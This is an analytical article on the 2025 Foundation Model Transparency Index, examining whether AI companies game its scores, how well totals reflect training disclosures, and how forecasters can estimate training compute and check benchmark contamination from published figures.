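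On the related question of which safety measures it used, Writer first gave a long description of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Writer presented DPO as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method that it called less stable. It later added that it used supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, the two methods in the sample answer. The scorers gave the point and cited those two. Some people use "RLHF" loosely to include DPO, so the addition may not be wrong, but it makes what Writer did less clear.

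IBM also earned the point for giving an outside party access to its training data, because it gave access to Schellman, a firm that audited it for a certification. Schellman's access may reassure customers, but it doesn't help researchers who want to search the data themselves.

These cases confirm part of the prediction, since some companies do shape their answers to the thresholds and some passing answers contain little information. But boilerplate doesn't explain most of IBM's score. Its report contains dataset names, suppliers, compute figures, language shares and test results that readers could not get from its competitors. IBM also says it holds back any model that averages below 0.8 on AttaQ, a public set of harmful prompts, and readers can check this rule against the seven scores it published for Granite 3.0, which average 0.85. Writer's report is more mixed, with specific figures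 on data, compute and staff alongside several answers that came largely from the samples.

### Longer answers, replies and refusals

Wan and colleagues also found that answers had become longer. The main reason is that they asked companies to write self-contained answers instead of linking to other documents. IBM, for example, copied its risk test results into the report, so readers no longer have to search a technical paper for them. The longer answers also address the required elements of each indicator more directly, which could be because companies are writing to a checklist or because they have understood the question.

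Length alone doesn't earn points. Writer used more than 200 words to answer the question about the objective of each training stage. It praised its methods and described how it carried them out, but the scorers found no clear objective for each stage and gave no point. Writer also earned nothing on train-test overlap, where it took the sentence about methodology from the sample but left out the percentages.

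Refusals account for some of the extra text. The report on Anthropic repeats the same sentence, saying that the information is proprietary, for 27 of the 100 indicators. Amazon acknowledged that it doesn't publicly disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google did so for 30. Google sometimes gave a reason specific to the question, such as the risk that someone could tamper with training data if they knew where it came from. Readers learn little from a refusal except that there is no point in searching further.

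Stock refusals are poor evidence of gaming because they generally don't earn points. In the first 17 entries of Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, every answer that relied on the stock refusal scored zero. The scorers said they gave no point on payment for licensed data because Anthropic had not said that a contract prevented disclosure. If Anthropic has such contracts, saying so might have earned the point. It instead added that naming licensed sources doesn't necessarily make development more responsible, which disputes the indicator but does nothing to satisfy it.

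The reply round shows more clearly how effort turns into points. Companies updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators and gained an average of 9.71 points, or about one point for every two updates, although a few of the changes came from the team applying its standards more consistently. Some updates added substance. Writer first listed the names of its capability tests and later supplied a link to the results. It also published a list of risks, after first saying that its list was available to customers under a confidentiality agreement. Other updates, such as Writer's addition about safety training, mainly brought the wording closer to the sample.

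Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the team compiled. The gap was widest on the upstream indicators, where only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point on 59% of indicators, compared with 17% of the model indicators and 22% of the downstream ones. This fits with companies supplying new facts, since insiders know far more than outsiders about data and compute. If boilerplate explained most of the gap, it should be widest for policies and procedures, which are easy to write about. However, the comparison depends heavily on IBM, because six of the 100 points went to IBM alone. It also includes credit for denials and for missing information.

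### Companies that let their scores fall

The strongest evidence against widespread gaming is that most large developers don't seem to be trying to get high scores, even though they know what earns a point.

| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
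| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

Writer scored at least 30 points higher than Google, Amazon and Meta, although the critics expected companies with large staffs to benefit most. Writer's organization chart lists 22 people working on its model, and the other three companies have far more people available to write documents. One company that declined to take part said its team was too busy to prepare a report, which suggests that the work takes significant staff time. Another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all do.

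Stricter thresholds explain part of the fall, so it helps to look at questions that changed little. Only nine indicators were identical in all three editions. For these, Wan and colleagues compare individual answers rather than total scores, and several of their examples of reduced disclosure are clear withdrawals. In 2024 OpenAI described how it enforced its usage policy, with automated systems, human reviewers, warnings, suspensions and bans. In the comparable text for o3, it said only that the model can refuse some requests for images. Meta had listed the kinds of behaviour it tried to prevent in Llama 2, but it published no such list, and no technical report, for Llama 4. Mistral's case is different because it moved from an open-weight model to a closed one and accurately reported the change.

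A score can fall without readers losing useful information. In 2024 Meta disclosed that it had trained Llama 2 on 16,000 A100 chips. For Llama 4 it disclosed 7.38 million GPU-hours on H100s but not the number of chips, which Wan and colleagues count as a partial loss. But GPU-hours are more useful for estimating training compute, since the number of chips is of little use without the length of the run.

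OpenAI gave up one of the easiest upstream points when it stopped naming its compute provider. Nine of the thirteen companies earned that point, and a company trying to maximize its score would have kept naming its provider.

IBM, by contrast, uses its score to promote its products. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* advertises the 95% score and the 23-point lead over the next company. It also says that transparency guided the work on Granite from the start. That may be true, but IBM scored 64 in 2024, and it disclosed much of the information that earned the other 31 points after seeing how the Index worked. Some of this information is useful, so IBM's wish for a high score seems to have helped readers.

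### Evidence from other indices and rules

Other indices have changed what organizations do, not only what they write. Bommasani and colleagues cite Kogen's 2022 study of an index that ranked technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen read the index's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clear influence. Bommasani and colleagues also cite an audit that found large gaps in the accuracy of three face recognition systems across demographic groups. A year later, those gaps had shrunk considerably, while two systems that the first audit had not covered still had large ones. The auditors tested the systems directly, so a company couldn't improve its result by describing its product differently.

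The closest parallel is the Aid Transparency Index, which rates governments and international agencies on how much they publish about the foreign aid they give. *A Race to the Top?* (Honig and Weaver 2019) compared donors' transparency before and after the index began to cover them, using data from 2006 to 2013 and more than 150 interviews. It found that the index changed donors' behaviour, mainly through professional norms, learning within organizations and peer pressure. This counts against the idea that scoring transparency must produce empty documents. But aid agencies don't compete to sell a product as AI companies do, and they have less reason to treat their data as trade secrets, so the result is more encouraging for subjects such as usage policies than for training data.

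A disclosure requirement can also go wrong by leading companies to change the product to suit the label, as happened with a US food labelling rule. From January 2023, food makers had to label sesame as a major allergen. A company that left sesame off the label had to keep it from getting into the product by accident, which is difficult in a bakery that also makes sesame buns. Some companies found it cheaper to add a little sesame flour to products that had contained none and list it as an ingredient. The labels were accurate, but people with sesame allergies had fewer foods to choose from.

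Some indicators on the Index create a similar opportunity. Writer earned a point for stating that it has no programme to give researchers free access to its model, while a company that runs one must explain where to apply, how it selects applicants and how soon it replies to earn the same point. A company also has less reason to ask its suppliers about labour practices when it earns the same point for not knowing. There is no evidence that any developer has closed a programme or avoided a question to gain a point. But if scores became more valuable, these indicators would reward a company for doing less, even if it answered truthfully.

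## Whether a higher total means more is known about training

Only a third of the Index's indicators are upstream, so a total score could mislead someone who wants to know how a company trained its model, even if every point came from a specific and accurate answer. The 2025 results from Wan and colleagues break down as follows.

| Domain | Indicators | Average | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
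| Upstream | 34 | 9.2 (27%) | 6 | 0 | 34 |
| Model | 30 | 13.8 (46%) | 13 | 5 | 28 |
| Downstream | 36 | 17.8 (49%) | 18 | 7 | 33 |

The average company gets less than a quarter of its total from the upstream indicators. Without IBM, the upstream average falls to about 7. In the other two domains, every company earned points for its terms of use, its change log, and stating who may use the model and for what purposes. Readers learn nothing about training from those four points, which make up more than a quarter of the 14 that Midjourney and xAI each received.

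OpenAI scored 35 and Anthropic 46, but neither earned more than three upstream points. Anthropic's three were all for how it acquires data, and it earned none for the data's size or contents or for compute. It earned full marks for its acceptable use policy, its policy on model behaviour, and its protections for products built on its models. These disclosures help a business decide whether to build on Claude, but they don't show how much data or computing power went into it.

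Wan and colleagues find the same pattern across the five Frontier Model Forum members in the Index. On average, these companies score considerably lower than the others on upstream indicators and slightly higher on downstream ones, probably because they guard the details of how they build models and have more staff to write policies.

### Two companies with similar totals

OpenAI's total of 35 is close to DeepSeek's 32, but the two companies disclosed very different things. Wan and colleagues found that they had the same result on only 53 of the 100 indicators. Given their totals, OpenAI must have earned 25 points that DeepSeek missed, DeepSeek must have earned 22 that OpenAI missed, and they must have 10 in common. If each company's points had been spread at random across the list, they would have had about 11 in common.

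DeepSeek disclosed the size of its training data, the length of its final training run, the chips and compute provider it used, and how it divided compute among its teams. OpenAI earned no points for any of these. OpenAI earned five of the seven points for monitoring its model after release and all five for protections in products that use it, while DeepSeek earned none of those twelve. A forecaster would learn more from DeepSeek's report, and a hospital choosing a chatbot supplier would probably learn more from OpenAI's. Neither could tell which report would be more useful to them from the three-point gap between the companies' totals.

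### Ranking companies by training disclosures

The results are published by topic, so the total can be compared with a rough measure of what companies disclose about training. The table below averages each company's percentage scores on four topics: data acquisition, data properties, compute, and model information. Model information covers the model's size and architecture, any models it derives from, and the computing power needed to run it.

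| Company | Open weights | Data acquisition | Data properties | Compute | Model information | Average of the four | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95 |
| Writer | No | 58% | 40% | 100% | 75% | 68% | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Yes | 92% | 0% | 22% | 75% | 47% | 66 |
| Anthropic | No | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 13% | 46 |
| Google | No | 33% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 11% | 41 |
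| Amazon | No | 17% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 7% | 39 |
| OpenAI | No | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Yes | 17% | 20% | 44% | 75% | 39% | 32 |
| Meta | Yes | 33% | 20% | 22% | 75% | 38% | 31 |
| Alibaba | Yes | 17% | 20% | 11% | 75% | 31% | 26 |
| Mistral | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18 |
| Midjourney | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14 |
| xAI | No | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 3% | 14 |

(In one passage, Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's total as 43 and Meta's as 28. Only the figures they give elsewhere, 46 and 31, fit the overall average of 40.69.)

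A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they put the companies in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a company's two ranks, and n is the number of companies. For all 13 companies, the correlation between the total and the four-topic average is 0.73, after a small adjustment for ties. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs rank in the top three on both measures, and the lowest scorers are near the bottom on both. The total is therefore enough to tell a high scorer such as IBM from a low scorer such as Midjourney.

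The total is much less helpful for the seven companies between those extremes, which Wan and colleagues treat as a middle group. If these companies are ranked by the four-topic average instead of the total, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI each fall three places, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each rise four. The squared rank differences add up to 4 × 9 + 3 × 16 = 84, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 84)/(7 × 48) = −0.5. In this group, companies with higher totals tend to disclose less about training.

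The reversal comes entirely from the difference between open and closed models. The four closed companies are in the same order in both rankings, and so are the three open ones. But all three open companies disclosed more about training than any of the four closed ones, and less about policies and monitoring. In this group, whether a company releases its weights is a better guide to its training disclosures than its total score.

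Some of the open companies' advantage comes automatically with the weights, since anyone who downloads a model can examine its size and architecture. But the correlation for the seven is still negative, at −0.61, when model information is excluded. The open companies also disclosed the size of their training data, which none of the four closed companies did, though this is far from a full account of the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

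### How much the example can show

Giving the four topics equal weight was an arbitrary choice. Weighting their 30 indicators equally instead, with or without model information, gives correlations of 0.73 to 0.76 for all 13 companies and −0.42 to −0.56 for the middle seven. The four topics also count towards the total, which pushes the two rankings towards agreement. Removing those 30 indicators from the total barely changes the correlations, which become 0.72 and −0.52.

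The example also doesn't depend much on who wrote the reports. Stanford CRFM compiled the reports on DeepSeek and Alibaba, and both companies still did better on training disclosures than Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which wrote their own.

Seven companies are too few to support a general rule. If they were a random sample from a larger group, a correlation of −0.5 would have a 95% interval of about −0.9 to 0.4. The result describes these seven companies in 2025, and a few new disclosures from Google or Anthropic could change it.

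More seriously, the four-topic average still counts points. AI21 Labs comes third largely because it earned 92% of the points for data acquisition, including one for a boilerplate sentence. A forecaster might well prefer DeepSeek's report, which has a lower average but gives the size of the data and more details about compute. The total can hide differences in what companies disclose about training, but this example can't establish how much readers learn from those disclosures.

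### What a proper test would need

There appears to be no published test of whether Index scores predict what outsiders can learn about training. The closest is a plan for a different scorecard, the AI Pluralism Index, which covers participation and inclusion as well as transparency. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes checking whether that scorecard's transparency scores correlate with outside measures of transparency, and whether companies keep their ranks when the weights change. Both checks would be worth doing for the Foundation Model Transparency Index too. But two transparency checklists could agree only because the same companies are good at filling in forms, so the first check would not show that readers learn more from companies with higher scores.

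A better test would measure the outcome independently of the Index. For example, researchers could write questions about training, such as how much compute a model used, whether its data included a particular archive, and which training stages followed the first. People who had not seen the scores would try to answer the questions from public documents, including the companies' own reports to the Index. The researchers could record how many questions had a supported answer, how narrow the numerical estimates were, and whether people working separately reached the same conclusions. Accuracy would be harder to judge, because the companies that disclose least keep the true figures secret.

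The researchers would also need to settle on the scores and the analysis before they saw the results. With 100 indicators, someone could easily find a subset that matched the outcome by luck. The 2025 scores are already set, so a team could use them to predict what readers can learn about the same companies' later models. The team should compare the total with simpler predictors, such as the upstream score or the single indicator for open weights. If either predicted the outcome as well as the total did, the other indicators would add little for a reader interested in training.

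The biggest practical obstacle is the small number of developers. With 13 companies, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.8, which includes both no relationship and a very strong one. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study would need about 29 developers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero. The Index team contacted only 23 companies in 2025, so even full participation would have provided too few.

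The sample could include more developers. Stanford CRFM noted in 2023 that the UK's competition regulator had counted 160 foundation models from more than 50 organizations. With 50 developers, the interval around an observed correlation of 0.5 would narrow to about 0.3 to 0.7. Scoring several models from each company would add less information than scoring the same number of models from different companies, because a company that doesn't disclose how much compute it used for one model probably won't disclose it for the next.

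### One total or several scores

The main argument for a single total is that people pay attention to it. Stanford (2025) could summarize the third edition for the public as a fall from 58 to 40, while cautioning that the criteria had changed. Few newspaper readers would follow a report on fifteen separate scores. A total also makes it possible to rank companies, and in the 2023 paper, comparison was meant to put pressure on those that lagged behind their peers. The paper suggested that some companies withheld information only because nobody there had considered publishing it. A poor ranking gives employees who favour disclosure a reason to raise the subject.

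A total also makes it harder for companies to advertise only their best results. Seven of the thirteen companies earned every point for protections in products that use their models, so with separate scores OpenAI could promote its perfect result there without mentioning its zero for compute. IBM advertises its total, which at least required it to do well on many subjects.

Pressure to raise the total score doesn't necessarily produce disclosures about training, however, since a company can gain as many points by publishing policies. Separate scores would let a journalist ask OpenAI why it earned nothing for compute when Writer, another closed developer, earned full marks. Individual indicators make the comparison more precise. In the 2024 edition, Bommasani and colleagues found that at least one developer earned the point on 96 of the 100 indicators, so the others can't easily argue that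 those disclosures are impossible.

Separate scores also show what a change in the total consists of. In 2024 the average rose by six to seven points in each of the three domains, so the total was a fair summary of the change. The 2025 changes were less even. Of the 16 points that Writer gained, 11 were downstream. IBM gained 12 upstream points, 6 model points and 13 downstream points. Mistral lost all 15 of the upstream points it had earned the year before. (The number of indicators in each domain also changed slightly between those two editions.)

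Any total also depends on its weights. Different readers may need different weights, and small changes to them can reverse close rankings. If each of the 30 indicators in the four-topic example were worth 1.5 points instead of one, DeepSeek would overtake OpenAI, 37 to 35.5.

Stanford CRFM publishes the domain and topic scores alongside the total, so readers can use both. The total is useful for getting companies' attention and for identifying the extremes. For a question about training, the scores for the relevant topic are a better starting point. On compute, for example, DeepSeek ranks third, ahead of AI21 Labs, whose total is more than twice as high.

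## What forecasters and researchers can do with the disclosures

A forecaster can often estimate how much compute went into a model even when the developer gives no figure in FLOP. The two standard methods are to work from the chips or from the model and its data.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The chip method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

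Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilization is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend some time waiting for data or for one another, and forecasters commonly assume 30% to 50%. If a developer publishes GPU-hours, that figure replaces the first two terms, the number of chips and the training time.

The token method uses the size of the model and of its training data:

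training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are its weights. To make a prediction about one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the model. Only the parameters in that part, called active parameters, count in the formula.

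Forecasters who have the figures for both methods can check one against the other. IBM's Granite 3.0 8B has about 8 billion parameters, and IBM trained it on 12 trillion tokens, so the token method gives 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. IBM calculated 5.66 × 10^23 FLOP from the measured speed of its chips. The two results differ by less than 2%, which is good evidence that IBM's figure is right.

IBM's measurement also shows how uncertain assumptions about utilization are. An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second, and IBM's chips averaged about 19% of that. Someone who knew only IBM's GPU-hours and assumed 30% to 50% utilization would have overestimated the compute by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6.

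### Working out Llama 4's compute

Meta published no FLOP figure for Llama 4. Its model card, which Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes at length, gives 7.38 million H100 GPU-hours for pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training. At full speed, the chips would have performed:

7.38 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion = 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP

At 30% to 50% utilization, this comes to between 0.8 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

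The hours cover two models, though, with 5.0 million used for Llama 4 Scout and 2.38 million for Llama 4 Maverick. A forecaster who took the total as the figure for Maverick alone would overestimate it by a factor of about three. The difference could matter legally, because the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The combined range includes that threshold, but on these figures neither model reaches it separately.

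The model card also supplies the numbers for the token method.

| | Scout | Maverick | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 GPU-hours | 5.0 million | 2.38 million | 7.38 million |
| Chip method, 30–50% utilization | 5.3–8.9 × 10^24 | 2.5–4.2 × 10^24 | 7.9–13 × 10^24 |
| Active parameters | 17 billion | 17 billion | |
| Training tokens | About 40 trillion | About 22 trillion | |
| Token method | 4.1 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
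| Utilization if the token method is right | 23% | 26% | 24% |

The token method's estimate is below the chip method's entire range, most likely because Meta's utilization was under 30%. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently because the chips must keep exchanging data as tokens go to different parts of the model, and a utilization of 24% is still higher than IBM achieved with a simpler design. The token method's estimate may also be somewhat low because it ignores the extra computation needed for very long documents. The true total is probably between 0.6 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and more likely in the lower half of that range. The range spans about a factor of two, which is precise enough for a forecaster plotting a trend over several years.

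Having both sets of figures also helps catch the common mistake of using a model's total parameters in the formula instead of its active ones. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a technical reference on the models, gives Maverick's total size as 400 billion parameters. Using that number instead of the 17 billion active parameters gives 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about six times what Maverick's chips could have done at full speed.

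Neither estimate covers all the computation that went into the models. Meta says it used distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, has 288 billion active parameters. Running it on one token takes about 2 × 288 billion operations, more than five times as many as training Maverick on the same token. If Behemoth had processed all 22 trillion of Maverick's tokens, that alone would have taken 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, again more than Maverick's chips could have performed. The published hours must therefore leave out much or all of Behemoth's work. They are a reasonable basis for comparing Llama 4's final training runs with other companies' runs, but they understate the total computation used to produce the models.

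### Useful figures that earned no points

Meta gave these GPU-hours as its answer to four indicators and a table containing them for a fifth, but it earned no points on any of the five.

| Indicator | Reason that Stanford CRFM gave for the zero |
|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | Not in FLOP |
| Compute including experiments | Not in FLOP |
| Length of training | GPU-hours given, but not calendar time |
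| Training hardware | Number and type of chips missing |
| Energy use | Power given in watts, which is not a unit of energy |

Some of these decisions are easy to defend. Meta's hours don't include experiments, and they don't show how many chips it used at once. (Meta did name the type of chip, and Wan and colleagues say elsewhere that only the number is missing.)

The zero for the final training run is harder to justify from a forecaster's point of view. The threshold allows estimates, so Meta could probably have earned the point by doing the multiplication itself. Writer got its figure of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP this way, by applying the token method to 50 billion active parameters and 4 trillion tokens. Meta published both quantities for each of its models, along with GPU-hours that fit them much better than Writer's do. Strictly, the threshold requires compute across all stages of training and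 Meta's hours cover only pre-training, but Writer's calculation also counts only pre-training tokens.

Meta earned a point for disclosing its carbon emissions but not for disclosing its energy use, even though it seems to have calculated the emissions from the energy use. It reported emissions of 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Multiplying its GPU-hours by the 700 watts it gives for each chip produces about 5,170 megawatt-hours. Dividing the emissions by that energy gives 0.387 tonnes per megawatt-hour, which is almost exactly the US average that IBM and Writer used.

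Forecasters can apply the token method to models from five of the thirteen companies, including Meta's Llama 4. Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer all disclosed the size of their training data. The first four release their weights, so anyone can find the number of active parameters, and Writer gave its number in its report. Yet only IBM and Writer earned the point for training compute. Among the companies that release their weights, only AI21 Labs withheld the size of its training data, so the method doesn't work for its models. The estimates cover pre-training and may miss a good deal of later training, especially for models that developers trained extensively to reason.

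### A list of chips without a duration

Meta earlier reported using 16,000 A100 chips for Llama 2, but without the training time, that number is consistent with very different amounts of compute. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second, so at 40% utilization 16,000 of them would perform about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in a week and 1.6 × 10^25 in three months. The one-week figure is well below the estimates for Llama 4, and the three-month figure is above them. Wan and colleagues nevertheless count Meta's switch to GPU-hours as a partial loss.

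Meta also published GPU-hours for Llama 2. A copy of the model card, Mintlify's *Model Details*, gives 1.72 million A100 GPU-hours for the largest model and 3.3 million for the whole family. At the usual 30% to 50% utilization, the largest model took between 0.6 × 10^24 and 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If Meta had used all 16,000 chips at once, it would have trained the whole family in less than nine days of continuous running, so 16,000 seems more likely to be the size of the cluster than the number of chips used in a typical run.

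For someone estimating compute, then, Meta was about as open with Llama 4 as with Llama 2.

### What IBM's and Writer's costs add

Forecasters also want cost figures, partly because they indicate how many companies can afford to train a model. Only IBM and Writer disclosed them.

Stanford CRFM records IBM's cost estimate for Granite 3.0 8B as $10 million: $4 million for data processing, and $2 million each for the final pre-training run, post-training, and the trial runs used to choose training settings. IBM assigned the model a share of the work common to several Granite models and multiplied GPU-hours by an assumed market price of $2.25 per GPU-hour, so the total appears to leave out salaries and licence fees. An outsider with IBM's GPU-hours could have worked out the cost of the final run, since 832,102 hours at $2.25 comes to $1.9 million.

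The breakdown is more valuable than the total because outsiders could not have derived it. Final pre-training accounted for a fifth of the spending on chips, so a forecaster who priced only that run would have missed the other four-fifths.

In a much shorter answer, Writer puts the cost at $7 million to $8 million, with about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research and development. Wan and colleagues interpret the $6 million as the cost of the final training run, and conclude that Writer spent 80% of its budget there while IBM spent 20%. This is doubtful, because $6 million spread over Writer's 340,000 GPU-hours would be nearly $18 an hour, about eight times the price IBM assumed. At IBM's price, the run would have cost roughly $0.8 million, which is close to the "just $1 million in GPUs" in Amazon's launch announcement, *Writer releases new adaptive reasoning LLM Palmyra X5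 with 1M context window* (2025).

The $6 million might include experiments, but then it doesn't fit the reported total compute. Stanford CRFM gives Writer's total compute, including experiments, as 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 25 times the figure for the final run. At the same price and speed, that much compute would cost about $19 million, more than twice what Writer says it spent on the whole project. Writer earned the points for total compute and for cost, but a forecaster can't safely use both numbers.

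This matters when applying the ratios to other companies. At IBM's price per hour, Llama 4's pre-training would have cost about $17 million. If experiments and other stages raised the cost by the same factor as at IBM, the whole project would have cost about $83 million. With Writer's compute ratio, the total would be more than $400 million. Meta owns its chips, so neither total is what it actually paid. Two disclosures that differ this much are of little help in estimating a third company's costs.

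### The largest models

Forecasters care most about the models that use the most compute, but disclosure is weakest for those models. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, maintains a database of more than 3,200 machine learning systems, with estimates of training compute for many of them. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. That is more than 170 times the compute for IBM's Granite model and more than 80 times that for Writer's model. xAI earned one of the nine compute points on the Index, for disclosing that it used its own computers.

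IBM's detailed figures can't fill this gap. A company training an 8-billion-parameter model can do many trial runs at full size, while a company training a model at the limit of its resources may have to experiment on much smaller versions. The final run's share of compute could therefore be quite different from IBM's, and utilization could also differ on a cluster of 100,000 chips.

According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how its researchers fill in the database, papers and other sources often don't report compute straightforwardly. The researchers use the developer's figure if there is one. Otherwise they use the token method or the chip method, and label each record by how far off the figure might be. The table applies the three labels described in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* to an estimate of 10^26 FLOP. Its last column converts each error into time, assuming that the compute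 used by the largest models grows fourfold every year.

| Label | Accurate within a factor of | Range around 10^26 FLOP | Error in time, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | About 10 months |
| Likely | 10 | 10^25 to 10^27 | About 20 months |
| Speculative | 30 | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27 | About 29 months |

According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, these ranges are now 90% confidence intervals, so the true value should fall outside the range for about one record in ten. The estimate for Llama 4 is precise enough for the top label because of disclosures that earned Meta no points for compute. With a speculative estimate, a forecaster could hardly tell whether a model was ahead of the trend or two years behind it.

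Large errors in single estimates do less harm to a long trend if the errors are independent, because the high and low estimates then tend to cancel out. But if forecasters assume 40% utilization for every secretive developer and the true figure is closer to 25%, all of those estimates will be too high by the same factor. Disclosures from even a few large developers would help correct this by showing what utilization is realistic on the biggest clusters.

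Missing disclosures can also remove models from a forecast. Epoch AI extrapolates current trends to project around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projections use data on publicly announced models whose compute Epoch can estimate. If a developer reveals too little for even a rough estimate, its model doesn't enter the data, and the count is too low. Forecasters could then mistake an increase in secrecy for a slowdown in training.

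### Checking test results

Researchers who study a model's abilities need other facts, starting with train-test overlap. To earn the point for disclosing it, a developer must report the overlap for every capability test whose results it publishes and explain how the overlap was measured. The usual method is to search the training data for long word sequences that also occur in the test.

No company did this in 2025. IBM said it had not measured the overlap for its Granite 3 models and would do so in a technical report on Granite 4. Writer said it had used a public tool from Stanford but left out its percentages.

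Even one percentage would tell a researcher a good deal. Suppose a model answers a share a of all the questions correctly, and a share c of the questions also appeared in its training data. In the worst case, the model got all of the overlapping questions right because it had memorized them. Its score on the other questions would then be:

(a − c) / (1 − c)

A model that scored 90% with a 2% overlap scored at least 89.8% on the questions it had not seen. The minimum is 87.5% with a 20% overlap and 75% with a 60% overlap. A small overlap would mostly settle the question of memorization, while a large one would give researchers a reason to write a new test. Word matching misses translated or rephrased questions, so a low figure is reassuring but not conclusive.

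Llama 4 is an example of what happens without this information. *Life After Llama*, a news article on Meta's later move away from open weights, reports that critics accused Meta of having benchmark answers in Llama 4's training data, and that Meta reorganized its AI labs afterward. Outsiders could download the model but not search its training data, so they could not check the accusation directly.

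Dates can help readers judge whether a model was trained on the test problems. Meta gives August 2024 as Maverick's knowledge cutoff, which is when its training data ends. For LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it reports results on problems dated from October 2024 to February 2025. Those problems should not be in the pre-training data, although Meta could have used newer material in later stages. Maverick solved 43.4% of them, compared with 27.7% for the largest Llama 3.1 model. A reader has more reason to trust that improvement than a gain on a test that had been on the internet for years. Publishing the dates is useful and takes only a few words, but it didn't earn Meta the overlap point and doesn't replace measuring the overlap.

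A second gap is that only AI21 Labs and IBM disclosed the code and prompts for rerunning capability tests. The wording of a prompt, the number of worked examples in it and the way a program marks the answers can all affect a score. If a developer reports 70% and a researcher gets 65%, the researcher needs the original settings to know whether the developer overstated its result or the two ran different tests.

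IBM earned credit for stating that all of its tests are public and that anyone can rerun them with common software such as EleutherAI's evaluation harness. The software contains code and prompts, but most developers that use public tests could say the same, and the statement doesn't specify IBM's settings. Meta published the number of worked examples and the scoring method for each of its tests, but no code or prompts, and earned no credit. A researcher trying to reproduce a result would want the code and prompts as well as these settings.

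Still, rerunning a test can catch simple mistakes. IBM's list of capability results gives a score of 8.15 on AttaQ, the set of harmful prompts on which a higher score is better. The other results in the list are on a scale of 0 to 100, on which 8.15 would be very low, but IBM's separate safety results on AttaQ average 0.85 out of 1. The 8.15 is probably a typing error. Because the prompts and IBM's models are public, a researcher can rerun the test to check.

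### Research that needs the training data and code

Some research requires retraining a developer's model with changes. For example, to learn what a dataset of legal documents contributes, a researcher could train the model with and without it and compare the results. That requires training code as well as data. IBM was the only company to release code for training its model. Meta provided a link to its Llama code, but the scorers found no training code there.

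IBM's release supports part of this work. IBM names its datasets and has published its recipe for filtering Common Crawl, so researchers can rebuild much of the public data. They can also search the public datasets for test questions to estimate the overlap that IBM didn't measure. This check is rough because IBM may have filtered out some of the matching pages and because some datasets it assembled itself are not public. IBM still earned the point for describing its data well enough to replicate, since that threshold doesn't cover data a company develops internally. Repeating the final run would cost about $1.9 million at IBM's assumed price, so most university groups would have to work with smaller models.

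Fully open projects go further. The best known is OLMo, a family of language models that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases with their weights, training data and code. In 2025 Ai2 launched OLMoTrace, which compares a model's answer with about 4.6 trillion tokens of its training text. Within seconds, it highlights passages in the answer that appear word for word in the training text and links to the matching documents.

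In one of Ai2's examples, an OLMo model worked on a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The tool searched the training data and found one line of the model's calculation, which showed that there are 210 ways to choose four items from ten. This is a standard calculation, so the match doesn't prove that the model had memorized the problem. A matching document may not be the reason a model wrote a sentence, and the tool can't find sources that the model paraphrased. But a researcher can open the document and see whether it contains the whole problem or only a familiar formula, which nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do for those companies' models.

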